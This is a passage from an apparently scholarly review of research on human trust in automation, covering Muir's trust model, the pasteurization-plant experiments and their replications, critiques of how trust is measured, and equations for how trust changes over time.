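An obvious weakness of Muir's analogy with couples is that a pump doesn't want anything. Lee and See call this a fundamental challenge, because loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers have made a similar argument about AI. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something more, often the possibility of betrayal. A machine that isn't conscious can disappoint its users but can't betray them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European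 Commission's expert group on AI, considered "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Others have adapted theories of trust to apply to AI.

Some philosophers go further and hold that you don't trust someone while you are monitoring them. By that standard, hardly any operator trusts a pump, because the operator's job is to monitor it. Ferrario and Loi have used the same idea to argue that explanations of AI decisions can't directly contribute to trust, because using them is a form of monitoring. But this is largely a dispute over the meaning of "trust". Muir defined trust as an expectation and Lee and See defined it as an attitude, and neither definition requires the possibility of betrayal. Someone who reserves "trust" for people can call the operator's attitude something else and still ask whether it matches how well the pump performs.

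The evidence is mixed on whether people respond to machines as they do to people. Nass and Lee found that computers with directive phrasing, such as "You should definitely do this", appealed more to dominant users, while tentative phrasing appealed more to submissive ones. In a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues, people played a game in which two players get the best joint result by cooperating. One brain region became active after cooperation with either a person or a computer, but another became active only when the partner was a person.

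Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in machines with trust in people, using a simulated pasteurization plant. Some participants could hand control of the pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the pump's performance declined. But participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, and no more likely to delegate to the machine. Trust was also more closely related to delegation when the partner was a machine. The researchers suggested that people share responsibility with a human colleague but feel solely responsible when they work with a machine.

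This objection weakens part of Muir's model. Operators can still learn whether a pump is predictable and dependable, and can expect it to cope with conditions they haven't seen, but they can't have faith in its motives. Muir took the heading of faith from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. Responsibility applies to machines only as an expectation about the people behind them, which is how Muir treated it. Lee and See take the same view when they write that automation embodies its designers' intentions.

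The moral side of trust may matter more when machines can talk. In a review, Everett, Claessens and colleagues conclude that trust in AI concerns morality as well as performance. Sheridan proposed that people will come to judge intelligent automation by moral attributes such as care, fairness and loyalty. A loyal system, for example, would remember how each user likes to work and adapt to it. He offered this as a hypothesis without data, and he didn't extend it to every machine. For the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, he thought reliability was critical and nearly everything else irrelevant.

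### Whether "trust" explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) accused their field of presenting common sense as science. They argued that researchers who use what they called folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence could prove these models wrong and that researchers apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted the field to study how people perform rather than infer uncertain states of mind.

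Their main example was complacency, but the charge of circularity is easy to extend to trust. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, describe how an investigator blames an error on a loss of awareness of what was going on, then cites the error as proof of the loss. Similarly, someone could say that a crew failed to take over because they overtrusted the autopilot. That explanation is circular if the only evidence of overtrust is the failure to take over.

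Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, adds that such labels can hurt people. He describes a prosecutor who argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in causing two deaths. "Overtrust" could be used the same way, because after an accident anyone can see that the operator should have trusted the machine less.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the original criticism, defending the concepts of trust, situation awareness and mental workload. They cited many experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily responses and self-reports, with computational models as a supplement. They also argued that trust is distinct from performance and that evidence can refute claims about trust.

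Muir's model can be tested, since the ratings she and Moray collected contradicted her prediction about the order in which the components of trust develop. John Lee and Moray later found that changes in a simulated plant's performance explained more of the variation in ratings of performance than in ratings of process or purpose, which suggests that people were not simply giving one general opinion three times. Trust also differs from reliance, since the two were only weakly related among people who used an AI system to check facts.

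The charge of overgeneralising is harder to dismiss, because most of the trust experiments that Lee and See reviewed used simplified simulations. Lee and See warned that laboratory results might not apply to workplaces where people judge machines by long experience and what colleagues tell them. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection therefore does not refute Muir's model, but it limits how the model can be used. An investigator who attributes an accident to overtrust needs evidence of the crew's trust from a source other than the accident itself.

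### A level to set, or something people do

Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw argued in 2013 that trusting is a continuing activity that takes many forms, so designers shouldn't treat it as a single level to set correctly. An operator in a milk plant might leave a pump alone while the flow is steady, check it every few minutes when a new supplier's milk arrives, and test it after maintenance before using it again. A single trust rating of 60 out of 100 at the end of the week would not show these differences.

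Muir could answer that her theory had always been about how trust changes, and that she distinguished a dozen forms of trust in her table. But researchers have mostly measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). In that study, 75 people completed 40 trials of a memory task. On each trial they tried to pick out an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did, which a single rating at the end couldn't have shown.

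Measuring trust repeatedly addresses the objection that it keeps changing, but a researcher who collects forty ratings may still be putting different kinds of trust on one scale. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) question how useful it is to give trust a numerical value when designing for real use. Lee and See's concept of specificity partly answers this, since researchers can ask about each function and set of conditions separately. But operators sometimes run a machine they doubt, losing some output, to find out how it behaves. They are relying on the machine to decide whether to trust it, and a single point on the calibration graph can't represent that.

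The objection limits where the concept of calibration applies more than it damages Muir's account of trust. It makes sense to ask whether an operator's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness for a particular job under particular conditions, but an answer averaged over a whole plant and a whole week may mean very little.

### Measuring trust by counting reliance

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, build a broader argument around an old complaint that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. Researchers typically vary how good an AI system is and count how often people follow it. Baltes and colleagues found the same habit in software engineering, where some researchers equate trust in an AI assistant with how often programmers accept its code. Yet many programmers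 use these assistants despite doubting their accuracy.

Suppose people follow an aid 85 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent accurate, and 65 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent accurate. Their behaviour fits the aid's accuracy quite well, but their attitude to the aid can't be inferred from these figures, just as an operator's attitude can't be inferred from a log of the pump's controls. This is a flaw in how later researchers measure trust. It doesn't affect Muir's model, because she treated trust as an expectation and asked operators to rate it.

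Someone's trust could match a system's trustworthiness by luck, and even a good measure of trust might not reveal this. Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits how trustworthy the other party is, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. For example, someone may trust a program to the right degree because they like its voice, but their trust won't fall if the program gets worse. Benk and Sokol note that some researchers call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. To establish this, researchers have to change the system and see whether trust changes too.

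Benk and Sokol argue more broadly that a tool's accuracy doesn't settle whether following it is a good decision. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Delegating the choice to the tool was only one way to deal with the uncertainty, since the hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

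Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, whose options and outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, in which people don't know all the possibilities or even quite what they want. Calibrating trust requires a fixed standard for judging whether the machine was right. A large-world problem may have no such standard, and an AI adviser may change what its user wants while the user is deciding. Other researchers have tried to define reliance more rigorously with statistical decision theory, which compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once somebody has defined the problem.

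They acknowledge a problem with judging decisions by how people reach them, which is that few would call the hiker's choice a success even if the reasoning was sensible. Their example leaves more room for calibration than they suggest. The hiker could trust the tool about distance but not about safety, which is what Lee and See mean by functional specificity. Muir's advice on deciding which tasks to give a decision aid is consistent with this.

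The argument does limit where Muir's model is useful. The dairy is close to a small world, because a thermometer shows whether the milk has reached 70 degrees and everyone agrees that it should. When people ask an AI system whether to change careers, nobody has an equivalent way to check the answer. Even a hiker whose trust in the tool's distances is perfectly calibrated might never think to ask about shelter.

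## The pasteurization plant experiments and their replications

Muir and Moray reported two experiments on a simulated dairy in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Because the experimenters set in advance how well the pump would perform, they could compare operators' trust with the pump's actual trustworthiness, which researchers can rarely do in a working plant. About two decades later, researchers in Japan and the United States rebuilt the simulation and replicated some of the original results, but not the order in which trust is supposed to develop.

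### The plant and its faults

The pump draws raw milk from the main vat, and a three-way valve after the heater lets only milk at 70 to 85 degrees through to the output vat. Operators can leave the pump on automatic, but they always run the heater by hand, setting the flow and temperature of the steam. In Jieun Lee's rebuilt version, the score on the screen is the amount of milk pasteurized divided by the amount drawn from the main vat. Operators also have to keep about 500 litres in the main vat, because the plant shuts down if that vat runs dry.

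Muir recruited graduate students who knew process control or thermodynamics for one experiment and graduate engineers for the other. According to Lee's comparison of the original with the replications, the original had six operators, all men, who could earn a bonus. They trained for at least seven sessions and until their average score reached 80 per cent.

Muir and Moray independently varied faults in the pump's control and in its display. In Lee's version, the pump ran at exactly the requested rate, ran 10 per cent too fast, or varied randomly around the target with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The display showed the true rate, a rate 10 per cent too high, or a rate with random error added. Every operator ran all nine combinations of control and display.

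Some of these faults look the same to the operator. Suppose an operator sets the pump to 20 litres a second and the display reads 22. The pump may be running 10 per cent fast with an accurate display, or it may be running at 20 with a display that reads high. To tell which, the operator has to check something else, such as whether the main vat is emptying faster than it should, and an operator who is busy with the steam may never do so.

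After a run, operators marked their answers on a 100-millimetre line. The questions matter for everything that follows, so here is what they asked:

| Rating | What operators judged |
|---|---|
| Predictability | How far they could predict the pump's behaviour from one moment to the next |
| Dependability | How far they could count on the pump to do its job |
| Faith | How well the pump would cope with other states of the plant in future |
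| Competence | Whether the pump worked properly and produced the flow they requested |
| Responsibility | Whether the pump did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk |
| Overall trust | How far they trusted the pump |

### What Muir and Moray found

Competence explained trust best, as Muir had predicted. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's output. It is hard to say whether the operators were wrong to react this way. Some loss of trust is sensible, because a fault that is harmless today may signal later problems. But an operator's trust has poor resolution if it falls as much after a harmless fault as after a harmful one.

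Operators used the automatic pump when they trusted it and ran it by hand when they didn't, and the correlation between trust and use was high. The more they trusted the pump, the less they monitored it, though this was not necessarily complacency. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Moray later argued that it is rational to check a highly reliable machine less often, and that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults.

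Trust changed very little with experience, apart from a few exceptions. According to Lee, one exception was that trust tended to grow from run to run when the pump had no error or a constant error, but not when its error was random. Muir and Moray then looked at which rating best predicted overall trust as operators gained experience. Faith was the best predictor early on, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

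### Five reports, three groups of operators

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure and did not get the same order. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reported two further attempts, the second with engineering students, and neither produced the original order. Lee's 2020 thesis contains two more pasteurizer experiments, called Study I and Study III. (Study II used a driving simulator.)

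The five apparent replications involve only three groups of operators, because some of the reports describe the same people. Study I is almost certainly the experiment published in 2021. The rebuilt plant, the procedure and the main findings match, although the published abstract calls the participants undergraduates and half of those in Study I were graduate students. Study III matches the second experiment by Long and colleagues, and the thesis draws on their paper, which was then under review. All three replications come from one team of researchers.

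The same team had announced its plan in a conference abstract, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*. The abstract contains no results, but it shows that the researchers expected faith to come first and so were not looking for the result they got.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the 2021 paper and marks it "failed". That is fair for the order of development but too harsh for the experiment as a whole. The studies for which the thesis gives figures compare with the original like this:

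| | Muir and Moray | Study I | Study III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 men | 12 men, 9 analysed | 6 women and 6 men, 10 analysed |
| Average score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Time on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Usually the better predictor of trust | Competence | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Best predictor over time | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except faith at the end of training |

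Lee excluded the operators who let the main vat run dry, three in Study I and two in Study III. This was practical, since they had not finished the task, but it removed the people who had the worst experience of the plant and whose trust might have changed the most.

### Trust followed the display

The most interesting result in the replications has little to do with the order of development. Lee varied the pump's control and its display separately, so it is possible to see which of them affected trust and which affected output. These are the averages across the nine plants, with both trust and score out of 100:

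| Condition | Study I trust | Study I score | Study III trust | Study III score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control | 80 | 95 | 81 | 90 |
| Pump 10% too fast | 76 | 91 | 76 | 84 |
| Random control error | 80 | 95 | 81 | 89 |
| Honest display | 83 | 94 | 84 | 89 |
| Display 10% too high | 79 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Random display error | 75 | 93 | 75 | 86 |

When the pump ran too fast, milk was lost and the score fell by about 4 points in Study I and 6 in Study III. The random display error lowered trust the most, by 8 or 9 points, but had no significant effect on the score. Trust also fell by 4 to 6 points when the pump ran too fast, which is the right direction, but with nine or ten operators Lee could not distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

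In two of the plants, operators' trust in the pump did not match their performance with it. One plant had a perfect pump and a display with random errors, while the other had a pump that ran too fast and an accurate display. In Study I, operators rated their trust in the perfect pump at 75 and in the fast pump at 80, although they scored 93 with the perfect pump and 88 with the fast one. In Study III, they rated their trust in both pumps at 78, but again scored better with the perfect one.

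This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that harmless faults lower trust, and with Muir's theory that a bad display can make a good pump look erratic. An accurate display should also expose a bad pump, but the results support this prediction less well. Nobody had told the operators what a pump running 10 per cent fast would look like, so they may have taken a steady reading of 22 as a sign that the pump was working properly.

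The question about overall trust referred to "the pump", which an operator could reasonably take to include the display, so the separate question about the pump's control is a better test.

### How far distrust spreads

Muir and Moray asked whether a fault in one part of a plant lowers trust in other parts. When the pump's display was bad, operators trusted the pump's control less, even though the control worked well. Their distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant, or to other plants. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* warns designers that an operator with misplaced distrust may monitor a good function needlessly and override its good decisions.

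Study III showed the same spread of distrust within the pump. Operators' trust in the pump's control averaged 81 when the display was accurate and 69 when it had random errors. The control was no worse in the second case, since every kind of control was paired equally often with every kind of display. In Study I the difference was too small to be reliable.

Some of this is reasonable. An operator whose display jumps about can't see whether the pump is steady, and so has lost much of the evidence for trusting its control. In Rempel's terms, the right response is low trust, meaning uncertainty, rather than distrust. A trust rating made as a single mark on a 100-millimetre line can't distinguish the two.

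The replications did not test whether distrust of the pump spreads to the three-way valve, because John Lee dropped the valve from the questionnaire after Muir and Moray found no significant effect on its ratings. Other experiments have tested whether distrust spreads between components, with less reassuring results than the original. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews them. In Lee and Moray's experiments, where operators ran two pumps and a heater, trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same, as in the original. But in later studies, people watched several aircraft gauges with an automatic monitor on each, and one faulty monitor also lowered their trust in the reliable ones, though by less. Researchers have since found the same effect with drones.

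Designers can't easily stop distrust of one component from spreading to others. In one experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, people received feedback on how well each component had performed. They learned to tell the components apart, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones. In another, researchers gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, and distrust still spread between them.

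Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or with a voice assistant. Everything worked perfectly in the first half, but in the second half the control for one room worked only 60 per cent of the time. When a single assistant looked after all four rooms, the fault changed trust in every room's control. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty room. In both versions, students used the automation less only in the faulty room, so a researcher who measured only use would have missed the change in trust in the other rooms.

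Perhaps Muir and Moray's operators kept their distrust from spreading between components because a pump and a valve are easier to tell apart than four gauges. But the later studies mostly found a partial loss of trust, which an experiment with six operators could easily have missed.

### Automatic mode and an impossible effect size

The operators in Study I left the pump on automatic 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original. Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, and that operators who found manual control hard may have lacked the confidence to persist with it. The original operators' bonus might also have mattered.

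The thesis gives the size of this difference as *d* = 23.67. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. A value above 23 is not a believable difference between two groups of people. The figure comes from a *t*-test with 16 degrees of freedom:

*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) = 50.20 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 23.7

Muir and Moray had six operators, so the two groups of nine that would give sixteen degrees of freedom must be the nine plants, with one average per plant in each study. Those averages hardly vary, running from 60 to 68 per cent in Study I, so dividing the 52-point gap between the studies by their spread gives an enormous number. The operators varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. By that measure, the gap is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large but not unusual.

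Even the average of 64 per cent describes few of the operators, since three of the nine used only manual control and three used only automatic. If one of those six had switched entirely to the other mode, the average would have moved by 11 points. Study III also suggests that the figure is unstable, because students at the same university used automatic mode only 27 per cent of the time. They were tested within a few years of the others, so three decades of technological change can't explain the gap. An engineering education can't explain it on its own either, since seven of the twelve students in Study I were also engineers.

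Trust predicted use less well than in the original. The correlation between overall trust and time on automatic was 0.31 in Study I and 0.09 in Study III, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Study III also measured self-confidence, which John Lee and Moray had found to matter. Operators spent only slightly more time on automatic in the plants where they trusted the pump more than themselves (31 per cent) than in those where they trusted themselves more (25 per cent).

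The design may be partly responsible, because distrust gives an operator a good reason to take over only if manual control helps. Lee describes the control fault as a fault in how the pump responded to a target, and operators set targets themselves in manual mode. Switching to manual therefore did not remove the fault, though operators could compensate for it if it was constant. For example, an operator who wanted 20 litres from a pump that ran 10 per cent fast could ask for 18.2.

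### Competence against responsibility

In the original study, competence predicted trust better than responsibility in every plant except the one where the pump ran fast and the display had random errors. In both Study I and Study III, responsibility was usually the better predictor, and competence was clearly better only in that same plant. Lee considers differences of culture and period but concludes that the evidence is insufficient to explain the reversal. Such a neat reversal makes one wonder how the researchers worded or scored the two questions, at least as much as how people's trust has changed.

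The wording of the responsibility question is a problem in any case. Muir had treated responsibility as an expectation about human motives, but the question was whether the pump does the task it was designed for and maintains the volume of milk. This is a second question about competence. It concerns the pump's contribution to the plant, while the competence question concerns whether the pump carries out commands.

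In Study I, the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 across the nine plants. Across all plants, responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in trust and competence for 62 per cent. Lee notes that the operators cared a lot about their scores, which could explain why they judged the pump by its effect on the plant. Among those who ran the pump by hand, competence predicted trust better, perhaps because they typed in a flow rate and saw whether the pump delivered it.

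None of the pasteurizer experiments has tested Muir's claim that people care less about a machine's responsibility than about its competence. To test it, researchers would need a pump that works well but serves someone other than the operators, such as one that managers have tuned to save electricity even though this reduces the operators' bonus.

### Why dependability keeps winning

In Study I, dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points that Lee analysed. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in trust after the first use of the automatic pump, 92 per cent after the first training session, 86 per cent after the last one, and 90 per cent in the plant with no faults. Faith never accounted for more than 69 per cent. Long and colleagues also found that dependability was the best predictor at the start, and that predictability and faith became important later.

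The simplest explanation for such consistent results is the wording of the questions. "How far can you count on the pump to do its job?" is close to a paraphrase of "How far do you trust the pump?", while the questions about predictability and faith are not. Someone can trust a pump without being able to predict everything it does, or without having any view about how it would handle new conditions. As Lee points out, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna themselves suggested in 1985 that dependability is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by trust. If so, an R² of 0.9 means mainly that operators gave similar answers to similar questions.

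This can't be the full explanation, because Muir and Moray used the same questions in English and found that faith was the strongest predictor. Lee translated the questions into Japanese, which might have made two of them closer in meaning. But the original result also comes from only six people. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and a regression on all three ratings leaves two degrees of freedom, so a single operator can change which rating is the strongest predictor.

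Nine operators are still too few to establish that one rating predicts trust better than another. In the faultless plant of Study I, dependability correlated with trust at about 0.95 and predictability at about 0.83, but the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly 0.77 to 0.99 and 0.37 to 0.96, overlap a great deal. Lee calculated beforehand that the experiment needed ten operators, but that was the number needed to detect a link between faith and trust as strong as the one in the original. Comparing how well two ratings predict trust takes many more people.

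The method adds its own uncertainty. Stepwise regression adds and removes predictors one at a time, according to how much each improves the fit. If two ratings are nearly interchangeable, whichever happens to fit slightly better goes in, and the other then has little left to explain and stays out. Statisticians measure the overlap with the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of variation in one rating that the other predictors account for. Lee treated values above 10 as a problem, which corresponds to an overlap of more than 90 per cent. Predictability and dependability crossed that line at two of the four points in Study I. Lee therefore ran separate regressions, and after the first training session predictability and faith together accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in trust, against 80 per cent for dependability alone. (The main analysis gives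 92 per cent for dependability at the same point.) The clear winner in one analysis narrowly lost in another.

Study III has similar problems. At the end of training, faith was the only predictor selected by stepwise regression. Lee also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without a given rating fit the data. They were 50 for faith, 45 for predictability and 8 for dependability, so faith and predictability were nearly tied. The thesis also lists R² values as low as −0.54 for this study. R² is a share of variation, so it can't be negative, and even adjusted R² could not fall that low with ten operators and one predictor.

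In Study II, fifty-six drivers rode in a simulated car that steered itself and controlled its own speed, then handed control back when it met fog or malfunctioned. Half of them knew more than the others beforehand about why this might happen. The results again seemed to favor dependability, which was the best predictor of trust at nearly every point, though faith predicted trust better after the practice drive among the drivers who knew less. But the thesis prints the same question for dependability and for faith, about counting on the automation to do its job. If the drivers saw the same question for both, the study can't show which of the two matters more.

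Other details also call for caution in applying these results to working operators. Lee did not have all the original settings, and chose a default pump rate of 20 litres a second when the picture of the original plant shows 80. At the lower rate, a 10 per cent error falls from 8 litres to 2, and the random control error falls from about 1.6 litres to 0.4, which would be easy to overlook. Nine of the twelve operators in Study I noticed that something was wrong but couldn't say whether it was the control or the display. The operators were also students who risked only a poor score. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied a working railway system instead, and found in *Understanding Is Key* that understanding the automation mattered to trust.

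### What an order of development could mean

Even if a much larger experiment confirmed the original order, it would still be unclear how each operator's trust had developed. The regressions compare operators with one another at each point. When faith is the strongest predictor, the operators who trust the pump most tend to be those who have the most faith in it. Muir's prediction, however, was about what each operator's own trust depends on as they gain experience.

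Operators' trust can depend heavily on a machine's predictability even when a regression gives predictability no weight. Suppose that after long training every operator rates the pump's predictability at 95, but some rate their trust at 60 and others at 90. Predictability can't explain the difference, so it drops out of the regression. Yet all of them might stop trusting the pump as soon as it became erratic.

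Something similar could make faith look important at the start. New operators have little evidence about the pump, so their answers may mostly reflect how optimistic they are about machines in general, which Hoff and Bashir would call dispositional trust. That optimism would raise or lower their ratings of faith and trust together, so faith would predict trust even if it weren't the basis for it.

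The points in time are also less comparable than they look. The last point in Lee's analysis is the plant with no faults, but operators in Study III ran the nine plants in random order. One operator might have reached that plant straight after training, and another after eight faulty ones.

The replications also do not settle the disagreement between Muir's stages and Lee and See's three bases. Lee and See attribute the original operators' early faith to what those operators had read about the automation's purpose. The operators in Study I also began with a detailed manual, but faith did not come first. Lee and See's theory could accommodate either result, because a detailed manual covers both what a plant is for and how it works, and they associate knowledge of how a machine works with dependability.

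The experiments provide better evidence about predictability than the regressions, because the researchers changed the pump and recorded how trust changed. In the original, random errors lowered trust more than constant ones, in both the control and the display. In both studies in Lee's thesis, trust was lowest when the display had random errors. Operators clearly care whether a machine behaves consistently, regardless of the regression results for predictability. It is still unknown whether they care more on their first day or after a year. Researchers could test this by introducing the same random fault to new and experienced operators and comparing how much trust each group loses.

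## Equations for how trust changes over time

To compare how much trust new and experienced operators lose after the same fault, researchers need to describe how trust changes from one run to the next. Muir's 1994 equation for trust does not include time, so it can't show how quickly a fault changes an operator's expectations of a machine. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) gives two versions of the equation. In the simple one, trust is the sum of the operator's expectations of persistence, competence and responsibility. In the other, the expectations also multiply one another, so an operator may have little trust in a competent pump if they doubt whose interests it serves.

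Later researchers modeled trust as a number that rises or falls from its previous value with each new experience. Their models differ mainly in how much weight they give to the previous value and to failures.

### Lee and Moray's equation

John Lee and Moray published an early model of this kind in 1992. People ran a simulated orange juice plant, similar to Muir's dairy but with two pumps and a heater that could each run automatically or manually. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On some trials a pump's flow differed from its setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent, with the actual error varying randomly around that average. Some faults were transient and others continuous, according to John Lee's doctoral thesis under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992).

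Lee and Moray first fitted a regression, which showed that trust depended on whether there was a fault and on the plant's performance, meaning its output as a share of its input. But the regression used only the current trial. It would predict the same trust on the first good trial after a fault as on the twentieth. They therefore fitted a time-series equation, which also takes account of the previous trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which work out as:

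trust(*t*) = 0.570 × trust(*t*−1) + 0.062 × performance(*t*) − 0.013 × performance(*t*−1) − 0.740 × fault(*t*) + 0.296 × fault(*t*−1)

Performance runs from 0 to 100, and faults are coded from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest. The last term is positive to offset part of the drop in trust caused by a fault on the previous trial. Trust(*t*−1) already includes that drop, and carrying over 57 per cent of it would be too much.

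Suppose performance stays at 80 throughout. With no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. The equation then gives these values for the largest fault, depending on whether it lasts for one trial or persists:

| Trial | Fault on trial 1 only | Fault from trial 1 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

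Most of the change in trust happens immediately, and the rest spreads over several trials. This delay is called the inertia of trust. A real fault would usually reduce output too, and every 10 points of lost performance would immediately lower trust by another 0.6.

The equation goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, as Moray told Raeth and Reising. Operators may still be drawing on those earlier trials, since each trust rating carries over part of the previous one.

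Lee and Moray's equation can't represent trust falling quickly and recovering slowly, although researchers often cite them for that idea. Because the equation is linear, the curve trust follows after a fault ends is the curve it followed when the fault began, turned upside down. The equation also doesn't keep trust within the rating scale. With performance at 100 and no faults, trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10.

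Applying the equation to faults larger than those in the experiment is also risky. Raeth and Reising wanted to predict how far fighter pilots would trust a decision aid that might fail completely, so they added a fault code of 5 for a 100 per cent failure. John Lee advised them that a code of 5 more likely meant a 45 per cent fault. No data could show which value was right, because nobody in the experiment had seen an average fault larger than 35 per cent.

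### Trust minus self-confidence

Self-confidence, in this research, is a person's confidence in their own ability to do the task manually. Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't. Their 1994 equation for the use of automation has this form:

automatic(*t*) = *a* × automatic(*t*−1) + *b* × [trust(*t*) − self-confidence(*t*)] + individual bias + random variation

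The first term represents inertia in switching, the tendency to stay in the current mode after the reasons for choosing it have changed. For example, if *a* is 0.6, *b* is 8 and the individual bias is 20, an operator whose trust is 2 points above their self-confidence settles at 90 per cent of the time on automatic. If trust then falls to 2 points below self-confidence and stays there, time on automatic drops to 58, 39 and 27 per cent over the next three trials. In the first of these trials, the operator still uses automatic control most of the time, even though their self-confidence already exceeds their trust.

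In the second of the four experiments in John Lee's thesis, an equation of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in people's use of the three automatic controllers. These figures are impressive, but they include the effect of past use as well as trust and self-confidence. Past use alone could account for a lot of the variation, because someone who used automatic control on the last trial will probably use it on the next. The third experiment showed that the equation also worked with different faults. Individual biases in that experiment corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that the bias term did more than improve the equation's fit.

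According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, faults in the system reduce trust, while operators' own accidents reduce their self-confidence. This difference depends on operators being able to distinguish their own effect on the plant from the machine's. In the experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, faults in the automation lowered both trust and self-confidence, and a period without faults restored them.

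The comparison between trust and self-confidence does not always predict use so well. In Jieun Lee's Study III, it made little difference to how long operators used automatic mode. According to Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off suggests that the decision to use it depends on trust and self-confidence together, not on the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task.

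### Preference that builds up to a switch

Lee and Moray's second equation predicts what percentage of a trial an operator will spend on automatic. In a later experiment with a similar juice plant, however, people usually spent the whole trial in one mode. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents a model that produces this all-or-nothing behaviour.

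They started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993. In this theory, a person choosing between two options keeps shifting their attention among the possible outcomes. Each shift pushes their preference a little towards one option, and they choose when the preference crosses a threshold. In Gao and Lee's example, automatic control loses 500 points if the automation fails and gains 500 if the fault affects manual control instead. Manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. If *w* is the share of attention that goes to an automation failure, the average advantage of automatic control is

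500 × (1 − 2*w*) + 200 × (1 − 2*w*) = 700 × (1 − 2*w*)

When *w* is 0.4, preference drifts towards automatic by an average of 140 points at a time, and when *w* is 0.6 it drifts towards manual just as fast. An operator who can't stop thinking about a recent failure might therefore switch, even if another failure is no more likely than before.

The original theory covered a single decision. An operator makes many, and each one affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee added beliefs that change with experience:

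belief(*n*) = belief(*n*−1) + (1/*k*) × [capability(*n*−1) − belief(*n*−1)]

trust(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × trust(*n*−1) + *s* × belief(*n*) + noise

preference(*n*) = trust(*n*) − self-confidence(*n*)

Self-confidence follows the same equation as trust, using the operator's belief about their own ability. Operators switch to automatic control when their preference rises above a threshold *θ*, and to manual control when it falls below −*θ*. Between these thresholds, they stay in their current mode.

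For example, an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6 and their trust starts at 0.9. The automation develops a fault, and the operator's belief in its capability falls to 0.3. With *s* = 0.5, *θ* = 0.27 and no noise, trust falls to 0.60, 0.45, 0.38, 0.34 and then 0.32 over five steps. Trust is below self-confidence by the second step, but the operator doesn't switch to manual until the fifth. If the fault then disappears and belief returns to 0.9, the operator takes another five steps to switch back to the automation.

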